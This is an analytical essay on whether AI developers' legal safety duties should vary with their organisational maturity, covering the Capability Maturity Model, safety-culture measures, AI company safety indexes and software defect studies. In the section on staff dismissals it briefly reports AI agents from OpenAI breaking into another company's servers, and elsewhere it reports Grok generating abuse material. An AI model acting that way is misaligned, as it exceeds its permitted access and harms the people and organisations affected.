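# Should Safety Requirements Depend on How Organisationally Mature the AI Developer Is?

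## What would it mean to base safety requirements on a developer's maturity?

Organisational maturity is the degree to which an organisation defines its ways of working, follows them, measures the results and improves them. Software engineers turned the idea into a rating scale in the late 1980s, after the US government asked for a way to judge the companies that wrote its software. Around the same time, nuclear safety experts began to write about safety culture, which is roughly whether an organisation takes risk seriously even when that means giving something up. Both ideas have since entered debates about artificial intelligence, where some writers want regulators to examine the company that builds an AI system as well as the system itself. Regulators could go further and make the company's safety requirements (its legal duties to test, report on or secure its models) depend on its maturity.

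Suppose two developers release the same model on the same day. The first tested it with a written set of tests that it has used and revised over several earlier releases. It logs every report of harm and traces the cause, and its head of safety can stop a launch that the sales team has already promised to customers. At the second developer, a few engineers tried whatever attacks came to mind in the final week. Complaints go to a shared inbox, and nobody is sure who could call off the launch. A product review, which assesses a particular model or system, would rate the two the same because the models are identical. An organisational appraisal, which assesses the developer's practices and record, should distinguish between them, and this raises the question of whether the law should too.

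One argument for giving all developers the same duties is that the public faces the same model however mature its developer is. That argument suits some products better than others. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) contrasts medicines with banking. A drug does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, and US drug law attaches its requirements to the drug. A bank's products can suddenly become risky if the bank's own processes fail, so regulators largely supervise the bank. The paper likens frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, to banks. Users keep finding new ways round a model's safeguards after release, so someone has to keep monitoring it. Some dangers also arise outside the model. A foreign government could steal a poorly guarded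 algorithm, for example, or a poorly vetted employee could sabotage the developer's safety systems.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) takes much the same view. It points out that a model can cause harm even when a company uses it only internally, and that an auditor who checks one component and infers that the whole organisation is safe has made an "abstraction error".

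If they are right, the two launches may not stay equally safe for long. But even if regulators should look at the developer, it doesn't follow that duties should vary with the developer's maturity. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which doesn't measure how well a company is run.

### The maturity scale

The best-known scale is the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University built for software. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, define process maturity as the extent to which a process is "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective". In their immature organisation, staff improvise as the project goes along, or ignore the written process if there is one, and managers cut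 reviews and testing when the schedule slips. In their mature one, the written process matches the way people actually work, and managers judge quality from data. The five levels are:

1. **Initial:** people improvise, and success depends on individual effort.
2. **Repeatable:** teams track cost, schedule and functions well enough to repeat an earlier success on a similar project.
3. **Defined:** the whole organisation works from one documented process, which each project adapts.
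4. **Managed:** the organisation measures its process and its products in detail and uses the numbers to control both.
5. **Optimizing:** the organisation uses those measurements, and trials of new methods, to keep improving and to prevent defects.

The scale ranks maturity but does not measure how far apart the levels are, so level 4 is not "twice as mature" as level 2. Paulk and colleagues estimate that moving from level 1 to level 2 can take several years, and each later step about two. A developer that improvises today might need four or five years to reach level 3, which is a very long time in AI.

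The CMM was a response to software that arrived late and cost twice its budget, not to software that hurt people. It was written with large government contractors in mind, and it says other organisations should use professional judgement when interpreting its practices. Its definition of maturity also includes the word "effective", which can make a test of the idea circular. If an appraiser counts good results as part of maturity, mature organisations will have good results by definition. A fair test has to score practices separately from harm.

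The CMM's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), covers systems engineering and purchasing as well as software. "Managed" means level 4 in the CMM but level 2 in the scale that the CMMI Institute publishes. ISACA, the professional association that now owns CMMI, also offers a version for AI, CMMI AIM, with independent appraisals, and markets it to businesses as a way to govern their AI and get more value from it. A legislator who wanted to write a maturity level into an AI law could therefore find an existing scale, though its makers did not set out mainly to protect the public.

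### Safety culture and safety climate

A developer can follow all its procedures and still not care much about safety. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and set out to define it in *Safety Culture* (1991), which calls good practices essential but "not sufficient if applied mechanically". The term refers to the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other goals.

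The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) likewise refers to a commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals" and lists nine traits. Some, such as planning and controlling work, would fit in a maturity model, but others, such as questioning existing conditions or being free to raise a concern without fear of retaliation, would not. In the example of the two developers, the rule that lets the head of safety stop a release is a sign of maturity, while whether the head of safety could use it without losing their job is a matter of culture.

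Safety culture is hard for outsiders to see, and insiders tend to judge their own generously. The IAEA advisers expected everyone who read their description to insist that they already worked that way. Researchers therefore often measure safety climate instead, which Beus et al. (2019) define as employees' shared perceptions of the importance and priority of workplace safety. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) distinguish the two partly by method, since researchers study culture through observation and interviews, and climate through questionnaires. Zohar, the psychologist who introduced the term "safety climate", calls safety culture ambiguous and hard to measure in *Measurement and Improvement of Safety Climate* (2024), and recommends climate as an easy-to-measure proxy. On Zohar's account, a climate survey measures what staff expect their organisation to reward. For example, it could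 show whether engineers expect thanks or trouble for delaying a launch over a failed test.

Both survey definitions concern workplace safety, but the people harmed by an AI developer's model are rarely its own staff. A climate survey for AI would have to measure the priority given to the safety of users and the public, and scores from factories or building sites may not apply to AI developers.

### Size, age, technical capability and hazard

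People often judge a developer's maturity by other facts about it, and a rule based on the wrong fact will apply to the wrong companies.

Size is a poor guide to maturity, though it is the most tempting one because a regulator can find it in the accounts. Small organisations can be very mature. *The 2001 High Maturity Survey* (Paulk, Goldenson and colleagues, 2001) found that organisations at levels 4 and 5 had between 60 and 30,000 full-time staff. Age is no better a guide. The report also mentions Motorola's software operation in India, which the company started with high process maturity as one of its business objectives. Developers can copy good practice from their first day, if they want to and can afford it, or go on improvising for decades.

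Technical capability is harder to distinguish from maturity, partly because "capability" has two meanings. In AI it usually means what a model can do, but in the CMM it means the range of results an organisation can expect from its process. Paulk and colleagues accept that level 1 organisations frequently make products that work, thanks to the "competence and heroics" of their people. A laboratory of brilliant researchers could build the world's best model and still be at level 1, because its next release would depend on whether those researchers stayed.

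Finally, maturity is different from hazard, which depends on the product and its use. A very mature developer can build something extremely dangerous, while a careless one can build something low-risk, such as a recipe app. The NRC expects a safety culture in proportion to the safety and security significance of an organisation's activities, and to the organisation's nature and complexity, so its expectation depends on what is at stake. The same is true of a law that puts heavier duties on the makers of more dangerous systems. Such a law is not maturity-based, even if those makers happen to be the mature ones.

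### Four possible rules

A legislator could use an appraisal of each developer in several ways, or ignore it. The table shows how four rules would apply to the two developers. "Standard duties" are whatever the law would otherwise require of anyone releasing that model.

| Rule | Developer with established practices | Developer that improvises |
|---|---|---|
| Same duties for all | Standard duties | Standard duties |
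| Lighter duties for the mature | Fewer duties, or less liability | Standard duties |
| Extra duties for the immature | Standard duties | Standard duties plus others, such as outside testing before release |
| Same duties, different oversight intensity | Standard duties, fewer checks | Standard duties, more checks |

A law can impose the same duties on every developer and still regulate how they work. It could require each one to keep an incident log and name a person who can stop a release, and the second company would then have to change its practices or break the law. Such a law makes mature practices compulsory, whereas under a maturity-based rule the duties themselves rise or fall with a developer's rating. The advocacy group ARI claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks of frontier AI.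 If that is right, even making mature practices compulsory would be new.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes something close to lighter duties for mature developers. Private bodies, under government authority, would certify frontier developers that opt in, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would count as a maturity-based rule only if the certifiers examined the developers' organisations and not just their models.

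Whether the law lightens duties for mature developers or adds duties for immature ones, immature developers have more to do. But lighter duties allow a developer with a good maturity rating to do less than the law would otherwise require for its model. If the law only adds duties, every developer must still meet that standard.

Oversight intensity is how often and how closely a regulator checks that a developer is meeting its duties. A regulator could inspect one developer every three years and another every six months, even if both had the same duties.

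### What has to be true for a maturity-based rule to work

The case for maturity-based safety requirements depends first on whether maturity affects harm. One way to test this is to compare how often developers have AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Incidents should be divided by exposure, because raw counts will mislead. A developer with 100 million users and 50 incidents has 0.5 incidents per million users, while one with 100,000 users and 2 incidents has 20. Even if mature developers have lower rates, maturity may not be the cause. They may simply hire better engineers, who prevent the harm. A regulator could then still use maturity to choose whom to inspect, but a rule that pushed developers up the maturity scale would achieve little.

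A regulator also has to be able to measure maturity. Two appraisers should give the same developer roughly the same rating, and the rating needs predictive validity, meaning that it forecasts harm recorded later and independently. The rating does not have to be perfect. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, uses the example of a 55 mile-per-hour speed limit. Some people drive safely above the limit and others drive dangerously below it, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an instruction to "drive safely". A maturity rating would make both kinds of mistake, marking down a careful team that keeps poor records and passing a company that ignores its own excellent manuals. But it would lack much of the convenience that normally justifies a crude proxy, because it takes a team of appraisers and a good deal of judgement, whereas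 a speed limit or a spending threshold is easy to check.

The measure also has to keep working once something valuable depends on it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* (2026), traces this problem to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that people who know how others are assessing them start to pursue the measure instead of the goal behind it. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance until the test was over. Maturity ratings look vulnerable to a milder form of this problem. Paulk and colleagues complained that users of the early CMM too often mistook its questionnaire for the model itself, and according to the 2001 survey, measurement tends to distort behaviour if anyone might use the data against people. Climate surveys may be even more vulnerable, because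 staff who know that high scores will spare their employer an inspection have a reason to give them. A study of ratings from a time when little depended on them therefore cannot settle how the ratings would work as part of a law.

Finally, the rule must not make things worse, which it could do even if it measured maturity accurately. Extra paperwork might take a small developer's only safety engineer away from testing. Lighter duties might remove the checks that kept a mature developer careful. The rule could also reward ignorance. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if discovering a dangerous property in a model triggered regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for one. Similarly, if a long incident log lowers a developer's maturity rating, the easiest way to improve the rating is to stop keeping the log.

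Equal duties for all don't depend on appraising a developer's maturity, and the other rules depend on it to different degrees. Suppose an appraiser wrongly gives the second developer a high rating. If mature developers have lighter duties, it may skip tests that the law would otherwise have required for that model. If less mature developers have extra duties, it avoids those but still has to meet the standard. If only the intensity of oversight varies, its duties stay the same, but a regulator may take longer to notice a breach. That delay could matter a lot for a product that could do great damage within a few days of release.

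## How is maturity measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

Appraisers infer an organisation's maturity from documents, interviews and questionnaires, so a rating depends on whom they ask, what they count and how they combine the answers. Trained teams have appraised software organisations thousands of times, and researchers have checked how consistent their ratings are. AI developers have had much less scrutiny, and most ratings of them rely on what the companies publish or their executives say.

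### How a software appraisal works

The Software Engineering Institute also designed a standard way to appraise organisations against the CMM. Jung and Goldenson (2002), in *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model*, describe the method and analyse 676 appraisals that used it between January 2000 and April 2002. A typical appraisal goes like this:

1. The team and the organisation settle the scope: which part of the organisation to appraise, which projects to examine and how many of the CMM's levels to test. The median appraisal covered four projects.
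2. The team trains, briefs the people taking part and gives them questionnaires.
3. On site, the team interviews project leaders, then middle managers, then practitioners such as quality-assurance staff, and pools its notes after each round. The median appraisal included 30 practitioners. They speak in small groups, and nobody should have to share a session with their own boss.
4. The team presents draft findings to the organisation, considers any new information, and then rates each area of practice.
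5. The team works out an overall level from the area ratings and reports it. The organisation's senior manager keeps the results. The Institute receives a confidential report but does not certify the level.

Four projects might be most of a small company's work or a small part of a large one's, so the choice of scope matters a lot.

The CMM has 18 areas of practice, such as project planning and peer review. Six belong to level 2, seven to level 3, two to level 4 and three to level 5. The team marks each area as either "fully satisfied" or "not satisfied", and an organisation reaches a level only if it satisfies every area at that level and all the levels below. In effect, the weakest area sets the level. Here is how the rule would treat three imaginary organisations:

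| Organisation | Level 2 areas satisfied (of 6) | Level 3 areas (of 7) | Level 4 areas (of 2) | Level 5 areas (of 3) | Total (of 18) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 17 | Level 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Level 1 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Level 2 |

Organisation A fails only at configuration management, which means keeping track of its software versions. A law that put extra duties on level 1 organisations would treat A the same as B, which does nothing properly, and more strictly than C.

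The rule makes some sense. If A can't say which version of its software it tested, customers may learn little from good test results about the version they bought. But this argument is stronger for some areas than for others, and appraisers do leave areas out. Three-quarters of the 676 organisations had no rating for managing subcontractors, which is a level 2 area, and most of those still reached level 2 or higher. That omission could matter for an AI developer that hired contractors to do its safety testing.

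Besides the version that gives a single level, CMMI has one that rates each area separately, so a regulator could see A's one weakness and require A to fix it.

### Would another team give the same rating?

Jung and Goldenson measured internal consistency, which is whether areas that should reflect the same underlying quality tend to pass or fail together. Their statistic was Cronbach's alpha. For *N* areas with an average correlation of *r* between them, it is:

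α = *Nr* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

The study analysed five level 2 areas, leaving out the one on subcontractors. The average correlation between areas was about 0.79, which gives an alpha of about 0.95. The study aimed for an alpha of at least 0.9, because people use maturity levels to make important decisions, and every group of areas it identified met that threshold. The high correlation also suggests that organisations as lopsided as A were rare among those appraised.

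The areas fell into three groups, though, where the CMM's levels would suggest four. The level 2 areas formed one group, the level 3 areas another, and the areas for levels 4 and 5 a third. Only 78 appraisals covered all five levels, so whether levels 4 and 5 are distinct remains open, but these data give little support to a law that would treat level 5 developers more leniently than level 4 developers.

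A high alpha is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a team is impressed by the first few managers it meets and marks every area as satisfied, its ratings will be perfectly consistent with one another but may be wrong. A high alpha can depend on very few organisations, too. Among the 78 organisations appraised at every level, alpha for the level 2 areas was the maximum of 1, but 77 had satisfied all five areas and the other had failed all five.

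Sending two teams to assess the same organisation is more informative. Jung and Goldenson report one such trial, from a pilot of CMMI, in which two teams working in parallel disagreed on only 5 of 79 goals. All five disagreements arose because new material was difficult to interpret. Trials of a competing international standard also found reasonably high agreement between assessors.

This agreement about goals is encouraging, but teams that agree about most goals could still disagree about the overall level. An organisation has to meet all of an area's goals to satisfy the area, so two teams that disagree about a single level 2 goal could place the same organisation at level 5 and level 1. A regulator who attached duties to the overall level would need to know how often teams disagree about it.

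The 676 organisations were an unusual group as well. Some volunteered, and others had sponsors who required an appraisal. Only 14% were at level 1, although an earlier study that Jung and Goldenson cite found most software organisations at that level. A law requiring appraisals would cover developers that had never wanted one, and their staff would have less reason to be frank.

Even perfect agreement would not make the ratings valid. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is very reliable.

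### Measuring safety culture

Safety-climate surveys use responses from staff instead of an appraisal team. Employees rate how strongly they agree with statements about their workplace, usually on a five-point scale. A survey for an AI developer might include the statement "My manager would delay a release to fix a safety problem." Researchers average each person's answers, then check whether people in the same team answered similarly before calculating a team score.

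Researchers check for agreement because safety climate means *shared* perceptions. Suppose everyone in one team gives a score of 3, while half of another team gives 1 and the other half gives 5. Both teams average 3, but the second has no shared view. Perhaps the low scorers have watched a manager punish someone for raising a problem. Many surveys also ask separately about top management and immediate supervisors, since a supervisor can ignore a policy that the chief executive believes in.

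These surveys are cheap and produce numbers that researchers can compare with accident records. But an outsider usually needs the company's cooperation to run one, and the staff with the worst experiences may already have left.

Another approach rates the whole organisation on a scale. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by how they handle information, especially bad news. In a "pathological" organisation people hide it, in a "bureaucratic" one it may stall in official channels, and in a "generative" one people look for it. The psychologists Dianne Parker and Patrick Hudson, working with the oil and gas industry, developed this into five levels. The right-hand column below is an illustration for an AI developer.

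| Rung | What might happen if an engineer found a serious fault the night before a launch |
|---|---|
| Pathological | Managers tell the engineer to keep quiet. |
| Reactive | The launch goes ahead, and the company takes the fault seriously once someone gets hurt. |
| Calculative | The engineer fills in the risk form, and the launch goes ahead if the score is below the limit. |
| Proactive | Managers delay the launch and look for similar faults. |
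| Generative | The engineer stops the launch, and everyone expected them to. |

An organisation only halfway up the ladder might do very well in a CMM appraisal, which matters for a maturity-based rule. Organisations at this level, called calculative, have documented procedures, follow them and collect plenty of data.

Assessors often place an organisation on the maturity ladder by asking its staff which descriptions fit it best. This can start a useful conversation, but staff can tell which answer is meant to be good. The ladder also gives an organisation a single position, though its maturity may vary from one risk to another. An AI developer could be generative about the theft of its models but reactive about harm to its users.

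### Asking executives about their own companies

One large attempt to apply a maturity model to AI relies on executives' unverified reports about their own companies. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), a project by Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024. Only top executives could answer, and only for companies with annual revenue of roughly $500 million or more. The survey also included companies that only used other firms' models, which most people would not call AI developers.

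The survey gave each company two scores out of 100. Organisational maturity includes governance, risk assessment and training. Operational maturity covers specific safeguards, such as testing for bias or defending against attacks. Scores above 87.5 earn the top level, "optimized". Reuel and colleagues found that 9% of companies reached it for organisational maturity, 0.8% for operational maturity, and none for both.

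They read this as a gap between planning and execution, and it may well be one. But the scoring would tend to produce a gap anyway, because a half-developed governance process gets partial credit, whereas a safeguard scores 100 if it is fully running and 0 otherwise.

The scoring can also penalise a company for recognising more risks, which is more worrying for a regulator. Executives first chose the risks relevant to their company, and the survey then asked only about safeguards against those risks. Suppose one company recognises two risks, which call for four safeguards, and has three of them fully running. It scores 75, which is level 4. Another recognises eight risks, which call for 20 safeguards, and has ten fully running. It scores 50, which is level 3, even though it recognises more risks and has more safeguards running. Reuel and colleagues found that companies reporting more risks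 had lower operational scores. They suggest that more risks make the work harder, but the scoring rule could also explain the result.

The survey records only what executives say about their companies' documents and conduct. Anonymity probably made them more honest, but Reuel and colleagues still warn that respondents may have given flattering answers and that the participating companies may not be typical.

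Companies may overrate their own maturity. In 2021 Boston Consulting Group surveyed executives at more than 1,000 large organisations and compared their ratings of their responsible-AI programmes with their answers about particular practices. It concluded that more than half of the organisations had overestimated their progress. BCG sells advice on responsible AI, and the companies supplied both sets of answers, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. Some consultancies now also ask executives about AI incidents, but those answers are self-reported too.

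### Scoring what companies publish

Outsiders can assess a company by its published commitments instead of its executives' opinions. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents explaining how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

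One maturity assessment uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 100%, and more important criteria carry more weight. Firm promises, such as "we will", score higher than vague ones, such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

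Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop theirs.

A strength of this method is that anyone can check the scores, because Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. However, the researchers revised their scores together until few disagreements remained, so readers can't tell from the results how often independent raters would have disagreed.

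The scores cover only companies' documents, not their conduct, so they can miss good private practices and reward promises that a company breaks. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public account of the model and its testing) despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The scores also don't measure whether a promised process is any good, so a company earns credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

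Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic's 34% score is for a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. A law that relied on such scores would need someone to keep updating them.

### Grading documents and conduct together

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. Its Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gathered public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey. Five answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Seven experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades.

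Anthropic came first with 2.66, on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral was last with 0.33. The index lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its results table but a C+ in its text. This inconsistency is minor in a report card, but it would be serious if a company's legal duties changed at C+.

Averaging also lets strong domains offset weak ones, whereas in the CMM the weakest area limits the overall level. Anthropic's grades ranged from B+ for sharing information to D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling extremely powerful AI. If the weakest domain set the overall grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie on D+, Google DeepMind would get a D and the other six would fail. Neither method is obviously right, and a legislator would have to choose one.

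Unlike SaferAI's scores, the index rates companies' conduct as well as their documents. That makes it a better guide to how companies behave, but a worse tool for testing whether maturity prevents harm, because one of its six domains, "current harms", includes each company's record of serious incidents alongside safety benchmarks and safeguards. Using the overall grade to predict incidents would therefore be partly circular. Dropping that domain would help, but perhaps not enough, because the panellists received the evidence for every domain. An expert who had read about a scandal might well give the company a lower grade for governance too.

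xAI's result illustrates how hard it is to interpret a change in grade. It fell from fourth place in the Winter 2025 edition to seventh. The panel had real complaints about its conduct, including reports that Grok had generated child sexual abuse material on a mass scale. But the institute had also added two indicators to the current harms domain, on incidents and military use, and xAI failed that domain. And xAI did not return the survey, which deprived the panel of evidence and counted against it directly, because taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. So xAI may have become less safe, or less open, or the measure may have changed around it. Probably all of these played a part, and the ranking can't separate them.

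The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true. It could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft. It also keeps the panellists' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed.

SaferAI's scores and the index agree fairly well on the five companies that appear in both. Both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last, but Meta is narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's scores and clearly behind it in the index. The two are not independent, though, because one of the index's domains uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and publishing a lot raises a company's score in both.

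### What outsiders can learn about culture

Published whistleblowing policies are weak evidence that staff feel safe using them. According to the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one. The panel judged that the records of four companies, including OpenAI, did not match their policies. It criticised Meta most sharply for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. The Future of Life Institute accepts that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture.

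A staff survey would be a more direct measure. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is running one with Coventry University for employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The questions cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops them and how their employers respond. AIWI has promised a report, but no results had appeared by early December 2026.

The results will be useful, but they won't rate companies. Respondents choose whether to take part and need not name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies. Anonymity helps people to speak, but a regulator would need to know which company they were describing and whether enough of its staff had answered.

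Outsiders can also watch what staff do in public, but this is often ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 amid growing concern about AI's risks. This could mean that these companies have serious problems, or that their staff feel free to talk about them. If a company's employees sign nothing, the company might be safer, or its staff might be more afraid to speak out.

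Dismissals are even harder to interpret. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

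The researchers dispute this. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that the company had brought in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed that OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI staff could previously raise concerns and disagree openly, but that their former colleagues are now afraid to.

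An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have enforced a genuine rule about confidential information, and its staff may still have concluded that they could lose their jobs for talking to outside evaluators. That conclusion would affect safety climate whatever the company's motive, because climate consists of what staff believe. Yet none of this could affect OpenAI's C for governance in the Summer 2026 index, which used evidence gathered four months earlier.

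The three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. Monitors with enough access could check things that published policies don't show, such as whether staff raised fewer concerns in the months after the dismissals.

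## Does higher process maturity mean fewer serious software defects?

Some software companies with maturity ratings also kept good defect records, so researchers can check whether maturity and defects are related. In the companies that published results, defects became rarer as maturity rose, and in the most detailed study the share of defects that were severe also fell. But a regulator would need to compare one developer with another, and the evidence for a link between maturity and defects across developers is much weaker.

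### Defect counts within companies

Diaz and Sligo (1997), in *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola*, compared 34 projects at a Motorola division that built electronics for the US government. Every quarter, each project scored itself from 1 to 10 on the CMM's areas of practice, and it reached a level if it averaged at least 7 in every area that the level required. Level 2 projects had 890 defects per million lines of code, level 3 projects 411, level 4 projects 205 and level 5 projects 126. (Diaz and Sligo converted the code to its equivalent in assembly language, to allow for differences between programming languages.)

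Defects therefore roughly halved with each higher level. The absolute difference was largest near the bottom of the scale. Levels 2 and 3 differed by 479 defects per million lines, and levels 4 and 5 by only 79.

These figures probably overstate the CMM's benefits. The projects rated themselves, and a team whose work was going well may have given itself higher marks. Diaz and Sligo also warn that Motorola was running other quality programmes at the same time. Most of the projects were unfinished, and although they adjusted for how much of each project was complete, that won't fully correct the figures if many defects appear only in final testing. The division was trying to start all its new projects at level 5, so the level 5 projects may have been younger, with more defects still to find.

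Level 3 projects were also slower and less productive than level 2 projects, which Diaz and Sligo attributed to asking staff to do too many new things at once. A law that pushed developers up to level 3 might have the same effect for a while.

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 products from one large IT company. Products built with more mature processes had higher quality. Those processes took more effort, but the company saved even more effort by having fewer defects to fix. A later paper gives the effect as a 1.589% gain in quality for each 1% gain in maturity. Taken literally, this means that going from level 1 to level 2 would triple quality, and going from level 4 to level 5 would raise it by about 43%. The exact percentages mean little, however, because the calculation treats the level number as a quantity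 and the CMM only ranks its levels.

*The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998) also supports the idea that the early steps matter most. It covers what seem to be the same 30 products, totalling 3.5 million lines of code written between 1984 and 1996. Quality rose with each round of improvement, but by less each time. If AI developers follow the same pattern, a regulator would gain more by distinguishing improvisers from developers with basic discipline than by distinguishing level 4 from level 5.

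Harter and Slaughter (2000), in *Process Maturity and Software Quality*, measured quality during development, in the customer's acceptance tests and in everyday use to see when the benefit of maturity appears. Maturity's direct effect was clearest during development and least certain in everyday use, where it was borderline statistically significant. However, products that were good at one stage tended to be good at the next. Harter and Slaughter conclude that companies have to design quality into software and cannot simply add it by testing at the end.

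That supports reviewing how a developer works as well as its finished product. But in the same results, quality in the acceptance tests was a statistically clearer predictor of quality in everyday use than the maturity level was. A regulator who could have only one of the two might do better with the test results.

### The share of defects that are severe

A typing error on a menu and a crash that destroys data each count as one defect. If mature companies mainly removed the typing errors, their falling defect counts would be little evidence of safer software. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter tested this possibility in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (2012), using 7,545 defects from a single inventory-management system with 7.7 million lines of code.

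One company built the system over twenty years. It started at maturity level 1, reached level 3 within the first twelve years, fell back to level 2 in year thirteen, returned to level 3 the following year and ended at level 5. Outside teams appraised its maturity. The developer and its customer checked each other's defect reports, including how severe each defect was. About 60% of the defects were severe, meaning that they crashed the system or stopped an important function from working. Minor defects were inconveniences or cosmetic faults.

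Harter and colleagues used a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the question was whether a given defect would be severe:

P(severe) = Φ(*a* + *b* × maturity level + other terms)

The other terms cover the project's size, its complexity and how ambiguous its requirements were. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. A negative *b* means defects are less likely to be severe at higher maturity levels. The study estimated *b* at −0.069 for development defects, which testers found before the customer accepted the software, and at −0.370 for production defects, which users found afterwards.

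Each coefficient *b* can be converted to a percentage-point effect on an average project by multiplying it by the height of the normal curve at *a*. For production defects, *a* is 0.348, where the curve's height is about 0.375, and 0.375 × −0.370 is about −0.14. So each extra level cut the share of production defects that were severe by about 14 percentage points, compared with only about 2.7 points for development defects.

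For an average project, the model's estimate of the share of production defects that are severe falls from 80% at level 1, the lowest, to 26% at level 5, the highest. The table gives its estimates for other kinds of project. "Large" and "complex" mean half a standard deviation above average, and "small" and "simple" mean half a standard deviation below.

| Project | Development defects that are severe: level 1 | Level 5 | Production defects that are severe: level 1 | Level 5 |
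|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 64% | 53% | 80% | 26% |
| Small | 58% | 61% | 79% | 33% |
| Large | 69% | 44% | 81% | 20% |
| Simple | 61% | 60% | 77% | 37% |
| Complex | 66% | 45% | 83% | 17% |

Maturity helped most on large and complex projects, and made almost no difference to the severity of development defects in small or simple ones. This makes sense because a few people writing a small program can keep track of it in their heads, whereas hundreds of people working on connected parts need agreed ways to coordinate.

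All these figures are shares, and a share can fall while the number of severe defects rises. If a company went from 60 severe defects out of 100 to 80 out of 200, its severe share would fall from 60% to 40% even though its software had got worse. Harter and colleagues rely on earlier research, including the study of 30 products, to argue that total defects fall as maturity rises. If that is right, severe defects must have fallen by an even larger percentage than total defects.

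The result for production defects is fairly convincing, but the one for development defects is fragile. Before any adjustment, the correlation between maturity and the severity of development defects was practically zero. The relationship was still not significant at the usual 5% level when the researchers controlled for size, complexity and ambiguity. It became significant only when they also let the effect of maturity vary with those three factors.

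A bigger problem is that the company's maturity mostly rose over time, and so, presumably, did its knowledge of the system and the quality of its tools. Harter and colleagues checked team experience, staff turnover, team size and the number of releases, and none of them made a significant difference, but their model has no term for time itself. The fall to level 2 in year thirteen helps a little to separate maturity from time, since they report that severe defects became more common when the level was lower. But that reversal was brief, and the company's level changed only a few times in all, so the effective sample for estimating the effect of maturity is much smaller than 7,545 defects.

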